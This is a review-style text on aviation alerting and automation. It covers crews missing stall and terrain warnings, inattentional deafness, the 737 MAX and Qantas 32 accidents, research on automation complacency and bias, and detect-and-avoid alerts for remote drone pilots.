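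Crews mishandled stall warnings and terrain warnings in different ways. All 13 crews near a stall seem to have noticed the shaking control column, but in nine cases the pilot's response was quite different from the correct one. Two of those pilots had never been trained to respond to a stall warning. Five crews kept flying towards the ground while a terrain warning sounded, as if they had not heard it. Three more seemed aware of the terrain warning but did too little, perhaps because they did not know where they were relative to the ground.

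Mumaw, Haworth and Feary (2019), in *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents*, examined 28 events in which pilots lost track of the aircraft's speed or attitude (how far it was pitched or banked). In 20 of them, the first failure was that the crew never became aware of a hazard. Thirteen of those crews had no alert, and the other seven had one but did not notice it.

Missing an early alert often led to a more dangerous situation. Of 16 cases in which the aircraft stalled or nearly did, 11 began with a loss of speed that triggered no alert or one that nobody noticed. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, the crew were aiming for 144 knots on the approach. At 127 knots, an amber box began flashing on the speed display, but it made no sound, and the crew were busy with a late checklist. At 108 knots, the control column shook. The pilots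 reacted, but not well enough to recover.

The 2019 study also had a category for crews who deliberately did not respond to an alert, for example because they took it for a nuisance. None of the 28 events fell into this category, which suggests that alert fatigue was not a common cause of these accidents. But a deliberate decision not to respond was hard to identify from an accident report. Mumaw and colleagues classed an alert as unnoticed if it lasted more than five seconds and the crew neither acted on it nor discussed it, so the unnoticed group would also include alerts that a pilot heard and silently dismissed.

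The same uncertainty applies to cases of disorientation. When an aircraft accelerates in cloud, the pilot can feel as if the nose is rising and may push it down. This false sensation is called the somatogravic illusion. Mumaw and colleagues list 11 events that may have involved it, mostly after an abandoned landing. Terrain alerts typically sounded for more than seven seconds, yet in nine of the 11 events the pilot kept pushing the nose down. Mumaw and colleagues interpret this to mean that the pilots could not take in the alarm, but the pilots may instead have heard it and trusted the false sensation.

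The second pilot can sometimes prevent a crash. On an Icelandair flight to Oslo in 2002, the first officer pulled hard against the captain's inputs, and the aircraft recovered 321 feet above the ground. The captain was flying in 22 of the 23 events where investigators could tell who was flying, although captains and first officers take turns at most airlines. A first officer may be slower to correct a captain than the reverse, but the study did not test this.

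All of these figures come from failures, and Mumaw and colleagues found no public data on how often crews handle these alerts well.

### Alarms that pilots do not hear

Inattentional deafness is the failure to notice an audible sound while concentrating on something else. To test for it in pilots, Dehais, Causse, Vachon and colleagues had 28 general aviation pilots make two landings in a simulator, with an alarm sounding during each (*Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, 2014). The alarm signalled a problem with the landing gear, according to *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014), an account from Université Laval, the university of two of the researchers.

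Every pilot noticed the alarm when landing in calm air, but when it sounded in the other landing, while they were dealing with dangerous wind shear, 11 of the 28 (39 per cent) neither reported it nor reacted appropriately. The pilots heard no series of false alarms during the experiment, so the difference points to workload rather than alert fatigue.

The order of the landings also mattered. Eight of the 11 had flown the wind shear landing before the calm one, so they had not encountered the alarm before. Dehais and colleagues concluded that earlier exposure to an alarm helps pilots detect it later. An airline crew may go years without hearing a particular warning outside training.

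A pilot who does not react to an alarm may not have heard it, or may have heard it and put it aside to deal with the wind. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by recording electrical activity in the brain. A sound normally produces an early response after about a tenth of a second, called the N100, which reflects basic hearing, and a later one, called the P300, which reflects attention to the sound.

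Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues, in *P300 event-related potential as an indicator of inattentional deafness?*, found that participants missed more than 31 per cent of target tones when their task was demanding. The P300 shrank sharply but the N100 did not change, as if the brain had registered the sound without attending to it. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, 13 pilots in a moving simulator missed 57.7 per cent of alarms in the difficult condition, but in this study both brain responses were weaker for missed alarms. Pilots who tended to favour sight over hearing missed more alarms, while working memory made no measurable difference.

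Brain recordings in a real aircraft also point to an early disruption. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* reports that, between 120 and 230 milliseconds after the sound, the brain's coordinated response was weaker to missed alarms than to detected ones.

These studies disagree about when processing fails, but together they make it unlikely that pilots choose to ignore every alarm they miss. The miss rates do not apply to airline flying, because participants were listening for repeated sounds as a second task. A real warning is rare, signals something urgent and usually comes with a light or message.

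### Startle and surprise

A pilot who hears an alert still has to respond correctly, often without any preparation, and the alert can cause both startle and surprise. Startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang, and it briefly disrupts whatever the person is doing. Surprise occurs when events don't match what a person expects, and it can last longer because the person has to work out a new explanation.

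In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams presented 18 airline pilots with three emergencies they practised regularly: a stall, wind shear and an engine failure on take-off. Nearly all the pilots responded well and in much the same way when the emergencies came as they did in training, but responses were less appropriate and varied greatly among pilots when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues found a similar effect in 2017, when 20 airline pilots followed the recovery procedure less closely in an unexpected simulated stall than in an expected one.

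Both experiments changed what the pilots expected, so they are better evidence about surprise than about the startle reflex. They probably understate the effect of surprise on real flights, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong sooner or later.

The results help explain how trained pilots could respond wrongly to nine of the 13 stall warnings in Mumaw's review. A pilot who knows a stall is coming practises recovering from it but not recognising it. After a fatal crash near Buffalo in 2009, US regulators required airline pilots to train in preventing stalls and recovering from them by March 2020. Most of the accidents in the review came before that training, and Mumaw and colleagues expected most airline pilots outside the United States to learn only how to prevent stalls.

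### Several alerts at once

One fault can set off many alerts, because each system that depends on the failed part reports its own problem. The crew then have to find the cause and decide what to do first. *Flight Deck Crew Alerting* (1994), a study of pilots' confidential safety reports, already listed six problem areas, including multiple alerts, missed alerts and alerts that were hard to tell apart.

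In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the problem or identify the right procedure from the failure messages, which appeared one after another. The messages listed the effects of the blocked probes but did not state that the airspeed readings were unreliable.

Mumaw's review includes a step for ranking an alert against other tasks but places no failures there. Competing alerts may still have contributed to some failures, because each failure could go in only one category. A crew who chose the wrong procedure because of a confusing mixture of alerts would appear under "wrong action". The review also ends in 2014, before the two accidents that drew most attention to competing alerts.

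### The 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft flies at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the original design, a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

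On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft left the runway at Jakarta, the captain's control column started shaking to warn of a stall, but the aircraft was not stalling. The captain's speed and height readings were also wrong. Two more alerts correctly indicated that the left and right instruments disagreed, but none of the alerts identified the faulty sensor.

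Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly reversed, and all 189 people on board died in the crash.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 from Addis Ababa crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees. The captain's control column shook, the instruments disagreed and a general caution alert came on. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew apparently used two cut-out switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the tail. This was part of the correct procedure, but the tail was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact the motor was running again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

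A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before with the same fault. Their control column shook for the whole flight, and they had to deal with the instrument alerts. After MCAS had moved the tail several times, the captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off for the rest of the flight. The crew completed three checklists and landed at their destination.

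### What Boeing assumed about pilots

A manufacturer seeking approval must classify each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and worse failures require stronger safeguards. If the manufacturer assumes pilots will quickly correct a failure, the failure looks less dangerous. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four classes.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out the assumptions behind that rating:

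- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the column.
- They would follow the procedure they had memorised for such a failure.

Boeing had pilots assess the failure in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the tail. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the column did not shake and no speed or height alerts appeared. Unlike the accident crews, the test pilots did not have to pick out the tail movement from several symptoms. The resulting rating was therefore a poor guide to how a crew would respond to a real sensor failure.

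None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew who landed safely showed that recovery was possible, but even they let MCAS act several times before cutting off the motor. A design that is safe only if pilots respond immediately does not allow for that delay.

The NTSB directed much of its criticism at the certification system. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, and Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models. The guidance did not say clearly how to account for several alerts at once. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had warned that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

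In seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing and other manufacturers reassess their assumptions, taking into account every alert that a failure could trigger, and to inform foreign regulators. It also called for tested methods of checking how pilots respond, and for equipment that shows a crew which action matters most. The NTSB based its analysis on preliminary accident reports, but its main criticism, about what Boeing's tests left out, did not depend on the final reports.

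### The 2020 law and the remaining MAX models

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. One provision barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying a new airliner unless its alerting system distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to do first. The 737 has no central display that does this, and Boeing had not finished certifying the smallest and largest MAX models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, when the deadline arrived in December 2022.

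Congress then exempted both models. AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications* reports that Boeing had resisted the rule because it wanted all MAX models to have the same alerting system. Pilots who move between models benefit from a common cockpit, but the exemption kept the older design in production.

In return, Congress required two changes across the whole MAX fleet, which the FAA (2025) describes as a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings. The synthetic system calculates an additional angle of attack value to help detect a faulty sensor. The shutoff would let a crew stop a false stall warning that would otherwise shake the control column for the whole flight.

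According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), pilots now must work through a long checklist after an angle-of-attack failure, and the new system makes this much simpler. These changes directly address what happened on the accident flights. They help less when a different fault sets off several alerts, because they don't give the crew a general way to rank them.

The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on 3 August, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and alerting system. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. In *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, Vasile (2026) expects deliveries to begin in 2027.

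The MAX 10's approval also triggered deadlines for the rest of the fleet. Newly certificated aircraft must have both changes from October 2027, and existing ones by October 2029 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Until then, airlines can keep flying older MAX aircraft without them. Those aircraft do have revised MCAS software, which compares both sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly.

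### How the crew of Qantas Flight 32 coped

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and damaged fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. The central display showed dozens of messages. The crew faced far more alerts than either 737 MAX crew, yet they landed safely with all 469 people on board.

The pilots first made sure they could control the aircraft, then stayed near the airport while they worked through the messages. According to Australian investigators, the initial procedures took about 50 minutes. The crew did not follow every message. For example, they decided not to move fuel between tanks because they doubted the damaged system could do it safely. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said he stopped trying to keep track of everything that had failed and concentrated on what still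 worked.

Several circumstances helped them. Five pilots were in the cockpit because the flight included a check of the captain's performance, so some could fly while others read and questioned the messages. The display put equipment failures in order and gave a procedure for each. The aircraft also remained controllable, and no automatic system was repeatedly pushing its nose down.

We can't tell from one successful flight which of these advantages mattered most. The Lion Air crew who landed safely also had a third pilot in the cockpit, which suggests an extra person can help when alerts compete for attention. Time was probably at least as important. The Ethiopian Airlines flight lasted about six minutes, and its crew had to hold the nose up for much of that time while they looked for the cause.

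## How strong is the evidence that operators over-trust automation?

Crews can also miss a hazard because no alert sounds and they have stopped looking for themselves. Experiments with students, pilots and controllers show fairly clearly that people check automation less when it usually works, and miss some of its failures as a result. It is harder to show that they check less than they should, and harder still to say how often this happens on real flights.

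### Watching automation that usually works

In the best-known experiment on complacency, 24 adults did three tasks on a screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and watched four gauges for malfunctions. A computer routine was supposed to catch and correct the malfunctions. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gave an early account of the results, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the full study in 1993.

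For half the participants, the routine's reliability was constant, catching 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some and 9 of every 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The 1993 paper reports that participants with alternating reliability caught 82 per cent of the malfunctions the routine missed, while those with constant reliability caught 33 per cent. Both groups had done well when they watched the gauges without help.

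The routine stopped working completely for the last 20 minutes. People used to constant reliability then improved, but they still missed more malfunctions than the other group. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor and caught nearly all the failures. The misses in the first experiment therefore came from having other tasks to do, not simply from the presence of automation.

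The instructions may have lowered the scores by leading participants to miss failures. The experimenters told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, though they also said that the routine was imperfect and needed supervision. The groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the gap between them.

### How often should a person check?

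Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Every look at a reliable system takes attention from something else, so even an ideal operator will check it only occasionally and will miss any failure that comes and goes between looks. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher must work out how often an ideal operator would check and show that this one checked less.

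In the gauge experiment, each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so catching every one required a look at least every ten seconds, or 60 looks in ten minutes. Those 60 looks would catch two failures with the more reliable routine and seven with the less reliable one. Someone who looked every 20 seconds would catch about half the failures and save 30 looks. Whether that is better overall depends on how much performance on the joystick and fuel tasks improves, which a count of missed failures doesn't measure.

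Moray's argument implies that people should check automation less when it is more reliable. But Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups whose automation had constant reliability, even though one group had more than three times as many failures to catch. People whose automation varied in reliability also faced the same average number of failures as those whose automation was constant. These results are hard to explain if people were rationing their attention carefully. However, the comparison between the two constant-reliability groups is weak because each had only about six people.

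*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to provide the standard that Moray wanted. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a simulation of this kind, and its best strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. People using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored less efficiently than this strategy would have allowed. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. This conclusion depends on the penalties built into the model, but it is a good reason not to infer complacency from a detection score alone.

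### Following an aid that is wrong

Automation bias is easier to test, because a researcher can compare people who have a decision aid with people who don't. Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA, describes one such comparison, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation with a tracking task, a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

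Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed alert six times and gave wrong advice six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, or 41 per cent. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

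Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. If those rates had held, the aid would have stopped helping once it was wrong or silent on more than about one event in five. That threshold, about 80 per cent reliability, is a little stricter than the 70 per cent that Wickens and Dixon proposed as the point below which an imperfect aid is worse than none. But this calculation weights all errors equally, and in an aircraft one wrong engine shutdown could outweigh many correct button presses.

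Moray's objection applies here too, since a student who obeyed every message would have been right 88 times in 94. But the students did not obviously use the attention they saved for anything useful. They tracked no better than students without the aid and found the work just as difficult.

The students also didn't think especially highly of the aid. They received its messages for 94 per cent of events but guessed 81 per cent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its advice by about as much. They gave these estimates after the experiment, when they may have remembered its mistakes more vividly than its successes. Even so, people who follow bad advice from an aid they consider mediocre do not fit the usual idea of over-trust. The students relied on the aid more than their stated opinion of it would suggest.

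### Do professionals do the same?

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested 25 airline pilots who flew highly automated aircraft. In the simulator, the pilots missed about 55 per cent of the failures that the automation did not announce. One scenario included a false engine fire message, and pilots generally shut the engine down in response, even though the other engine indications contradicted the message.

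When explaining their decisions afterwards, pilots tended to remember supporting cues that had never appeared. This makes the error hard for them to notice and correct, because they remember having checked. Crews interviewed after an incident may therefore overstate how carefully they verified an alert.

No group flew the same scenarios without automation, so the 55 per cent figure does not show how many failures pilots missed because of the automation. The later student study, done partly for this reason, included that comparison but did not test experienced pilots. The pilot study does show that experience does not guarantee that pilots will avoid these errors.

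*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft choosing their own routes. When the aid was reliable, controllers did better and found the work easier. In a second experiment, they detected a particular conflict more often without an aid than with an inaccurate one, so they evidently had the skill to find it. However, one kind of conflict in a simulation is a narrow basis for estimating how often an inaccurate aid would lead controllers to miss conflicts at work.

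### Attention and calibrated trust

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brings these findings together and treats the two problems as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Automated tasks rarely need the operator's input, while manual tasks need it constantly, so attention drifts towards the manual ones. Each period without a failure seems to justify this, and the operator is looking elsewhere when the automation fails.

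Automation bias can occur even when the operator looks at the right information. After a fire message, a pilot may glance at the engine gauges and not register that they are normal, because the pilot has already accepted the message. According to the review, complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove complacency. Automation bias also occurs in teams, so a second pilot is not a complete safeguard.

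This account fits the gauge experiment, where people missed failures only when they had other tasks. It also fits the drone simulation by Wickens and colleagues, in which student pilots with a perfect alert spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges as those with no alert. If the account is right, telling operators to be more vigilant will do little because they have no attention to spare, and reducing their other tasks should help more.

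Trust still matters because it influences where people choose to look. Lee and See (2004) argued that designers should aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do. Raising trust is therefore as likely to do harm as good unless the automation is capable enough to justify it.

Lee and See also distinguished calibration from resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the automation's capability changes. Specificity is whether a person trusts a particular function at a particular time or the system as a whole. A pilot could have the right average level of trust in an autopilot and still trust it in the one mode where it does not protect the aircraft. Asking pilots how much they trust "the automation" would not reveal this.

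### Does more automation make a failure worse?

More capable automation leaves the operator with less to do, and possibly less aware of what is happening when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Their 2014 meta-analysis tested it using 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took on later stages of the work, such as choosing an action, or did more within one stage.

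For each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and checked whether performance rose or fell with automation. The resulting correlation ranges from −1, meaning performance got worse with every step up in automation, to +1, meaning it got better with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
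| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures measure how consistently performance changed but not by how much, so a system that slowed operators by one second could score the same as one that made them miss every failure.

The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared a system that only analysed the situation with one that also chose the action. The correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 when it broke down. The suggested reason is that people who choose an action themselves have to understand the situation first, and they still have that understanding when the automation fails. In collision avoidance, moving from a traffic advisory to a resolution advisory adds this choice of action to the system's role.

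The −0.90 figure deserves less weight than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same Berlin research group ran both. Risk plausibly increases sharply when automation starts choosing actions, but two experiments are not enough to establish this as a general rule for aircraft.

The 18 experiments include Metzger and Parasuraman's study of controllers and Arathi Sethumadhavan's study of air traffic control. General Aviation News (2009) reported that Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had worked with more automation were worse at detecting collisions. The participants were not professionals, which is typical of this research. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts in a realistic simulation.

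### The test with nuclear power crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, challenged the lumberjack effect by studying the kind of people missing from the meta-analysis. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator, using a system that automated the procedures to different degrees. With more automation, the crews' awareness of the situation improved and they handled failures no worse. Their workload did not fall, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it should.

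Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which is about what happens when the automated assistant itself stops or gives bad advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant stuck while the automated procedures kept working, and a good assistant might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also pointed out that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current readings. A crew could know that a valve's position was important without knowing whether it was open.

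These are good objections, and the experiment was small, with only eight crews in each condition. The crews also rated themselves as more out of touch when they had more automation, as predicted. But showing that this experiment had faults does not provide the missing evidence about professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept this, and say that whether the effect applies to real workplaces is an open question.

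Distinguishing failures of the aircraft from failures of the aid is useful for pilots. An automated checklist might help a crew handle a hydraulic leak but mislead them badly if it misdiagnosed the leak. A trial that included only aircraft failures would make the checklist look safer than it is.

### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent visually. The captain at the controls was still training on the 777, with an instructor in the other seat.

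The aircraft was too high, and the captain selected an autopilot mode that he thought would bring it down faster. Instead, the autopilot began to climb towards a higher altitude, already set in case the crew abandoned the landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. These actions put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into a "hold" state in which it no longer controlled speed. He expected it to keep the aircraft at the target speed of 137 knots, as it would have done in most other modes.

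The speed fell to about 103 knots, as shown on the displays in front of the three pilots in the cockpit. A low-speed caution sounded about 11 seconds before impact. The crew tried to abandon the landing only in the last few seconds, too late for the engines to lift the aircraft clear.

The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of speed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also criticised the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained them. In Lee and See's terms, the captain's trust lacked specificity. It was reasonable in general to trust the autothrottle to hold the speed, but wrong given its state at that moment. The only sign of the difference in the cockpit was a small written indication.

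The accident is therefore good evidence that a crew can rely on a protection that is not there. It is less clear evidence of complacency, because the crew were busy correcting a bad approach, some were tired, and one had misunderstood the equipment. A captain who believes that a system is holding the speed will check the speed less, but a false belief needs a different remedy from carelessness.

### Is complacency only a label?

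Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized explanations of this sort more broadly. They argued that "complacency" replaces one label with another without breaking the problem into measurable parts, that it is impossible to disprove, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to explain. For example, an investigator might say that a crew failed to watch their speed because they were complacent, and then cite the unwatched speed as proof of their complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to concentrate on what people do and guess less about their states of mind.

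In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the related concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers had measured all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and could distinguish them from performance. They also argued that a theory built on these concepts could make predictions that tests could prove false.

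The criticism is strongest against accident reports, where an investigator already knows that the crew missed something and has no independent measure of how closely they were watching. It is weaker against the experiments, because their results could have contradicted the predictions that people would miss more failures when the automation's reliability was constant and that this effect would need competing tasks. Eye-tracking studies partly meet both Moray's demand and Dekker and Hollnagel's, because they record how often a person checked instead of inferring it from a missed failure.

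### What training achieves

Telling people that automation can fail is not enough to prevent over-trust. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid was fallible, but most still followed its wrong advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

People check an automated aid more after seeing it fail than after only being warned that it might. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed the plant's faults. During training, some participants saw the aid make mistakes, while others were only told that it might. The researchers compared the information participants looked at with the information they needed to verify each diagnosis. This gave them a standard for adequate checking, which the gauge experiment had lacked.

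People who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, but they still did not check everything they needed to. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The training therefore reduced complacency without removing it, which is compatible with the review's pessimism about preventing automation bias.

None of the 18 experiments in the lumberjack meta-analysis included training of this kind. Airline pilots practise some automation failures in simulators, so they may cope better than these experiments suggest. But the experiments on surprise suggest that such practice may not carry over to failures pilots don't expect.

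Trying to make people feel responsible has worked less well. Mosier and colleagues held some pilots accountable for aspects of their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But they may have been more careful pilots to begin with, so the finding does not show that an airline could produce the same behaviour by holding pilots accountable.

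Another option is to return the task to the operator from time to time. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues switched one of three tasks between automatic and manual control every ten minutes. Participants generally performed better on the other tasks during the automated periods and showed no lasting loss of skill when manual control returned. Their supervision of the automation was still patchy, and they later reported only half of its small errors in tracking and a quarter of those in managing fuel, although some may have noticed errors and forgotten them before being asked.

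Research on pilots has not filled these gaps. *Quantifying Pilot Performance and Mental Workload in Modern Aviation Systems* (2025) reviewed 90 studies published up to March 2024, just over half of them since 2020. Nearly 70 per cent collected physiological data such as eye movements or heart activity, but only about 20 per cent examined how pilots interact with automation. Many had seven or fewer pilots. Even if all seven pilots in a study noticed an automation failure, the true rate of missing it could still be as high as 35 per cent.

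## What changes when pilots are remote, fewer, or responsible for several aircraft?

Most of the pilots in the accidents described so far could look out of a window and had a colleague beside them. Remote pilots, operators of several drones and pilots alone in an airliner cockpit lack the view, the colleague or both, so missed alerts and needless alerts both do more harm.

### Staying "well clear" without a view

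Flight rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft and to pass "well clear" of them. In a cockpit, the pilot judges this by eye. The remote pilot of a large drone sits at a ground control station, sometimes with video from a nose camera, which Santiago and Mueller (2015), in *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System's Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear*, compare to looking through a soda straw. Bleakley and Sunil, in *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, say video can help a pilot find a runway but is not good enough for avoiding traffic. Remote pilots therefore need a detect-and-avoid system, in which radar and radio receivers on the drone find nearby aircraft and a display on the ground shows them.

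Engineers also had to define "well clear" numerically. In the standard for cruising flight, a drone loses well clear when three conditions hold at once: another aircraft is within 450 feet vertically, it is on course to pass within about 4,000 feet horizontally, and modified tau (the time measure that TCAS II uses) is 35 seconds or less. These limits are much wider than those for a near-collision. Santiago and Mueller explain that the boundary should be wide enough to keep the other aircraft's collision-avoidance system from reacting, but narrow enough that drones don't disrupt traffic with large detours.

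Williams, Mofle and Choi (2021), in *Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems*, describe three main alerts.

| Alert | What the system predicts | Spoken words | What the pilot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive (yellow) | The other aircraft will pass 450 to 700 feet above or below | "Traffic, monitor" | Hold altitude and watch |
| Corrective (yellow) | Loss of well clear in about 55 seconds | "Traffic, avoid" | Agree a manoeuvre with the controller, then fly it |
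| Warning (red) | Loss of well clear in about 25 seconds | "Traffic, maneuver now" | Manoeuvre first, then tell the controller |

Lead times vary between descriptions of the standard. Bleakley and Sunil give 75 seconds for the corrective alert and 55 for the warning.

The alerts signal when to act, and coloured guidance bands help the pilot decide how. A yellow or red arc on the compass ring marks headings that would lead to a loss of well clear, and similar bands on the altitude scale mark unsafe heights. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones, divides the headings ahead into 13 bands of 15 degrees each. The pilot can choose any heading outside the coloured bands.

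### Does a separate warning improve the response?

Some members of the committee that wrote the standard wanted to reserve red warnings for imminent collisions and use only yellow cautions for staying well clear. To test this idea, Monk, Fern and colleagues compared three displays in a NASA study, *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, in which 15 pilots each flew a simulated Reaper drone through 60 encounters. The warning made little difference when the first alert came more than 25 seconds before loss of well clear. The table covers the urgent encounters, where the first alert came 25 seconds or less before.

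| | Caution only | Spoken warning added | Spoken warning and red symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to send a manoeuvre | 12.6 s | 8.9 s | 8.1 s |
| Pilot called the controller first | 76% | 42% | 12% |
| Loss of well clear | 47.1% | 40.8% | 15.5% |

The main benefit was that pilots stopped asking permission when they had no time to wait for it. The red symbol mattered because all the spoken alerts began with "Traffic", so a pilot already talking to the controller could miss the change from "avoid" to "maneuver now".

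The size of the benefit is uncertain. Only five pilots used each display, and three of the five with cautions alone called the controller before every manoeuvre, however close the other aircraft was. Pilots with a warning had also learned in training to manoeuvre before calling when it appeared, whereas those without one had to use their own judgement. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having a clear rule about when to manoeuvre first.

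Monk, Fern and Roberts (2018), *Warning Alert HITL*, also reports 30 losses of well clear that were caused by the guidance and are left out of the percentages above. The bands were calculated as if the drone could turn instantly, so some headings that looked safe led it into a conflict as it turned. Pilots remained confident in the display, and one insisted, "I was safe… I already flew into the green bands". Including these cases, there were 60 losses with cautions alone, 50 with the spoken warning and 26 with the full warning. The warning still helped, but it did not stop pilots from trusting bad guidance.

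Earlier NASA simulations support this. Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, compared one simulation without the 25-second warning and one with it. Without the warning, slow responses accounted for 79 per cent of the losses of well clear that were the pilot's fault; with it, they accounted for 13 per cent. The displays also differed in other ways, so the warning may not explain the whole change. In a smaller test, other aircraft swerved towards the drone with at most ten seconds to spare. Pilots responded in 7.0 seconds with the warning and 11.6 without it, but well clear was still lost in 99 per cent of these encounters. The faster response only made the losses shorter and less severe.

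None of this tests alert fatigue. In the 15-pilot experiment, scripted encounters occurred about every three minutes, and each would have led to a loss of well clear if the pilot had done nothing. Pilots in that simulation could therefore trust every alert, which would not be true in service.

### A quieter preventive alert

The preventive alert is the one most likely to be a nuisance, because it interrupts the pilot about an aircraft that the pilot doesn't need to avoid. Under the FAA's definitions it should be an advisory, but the detect-and-avoid standard classifies it as a caution, with a voice alert and a yellow symbol.

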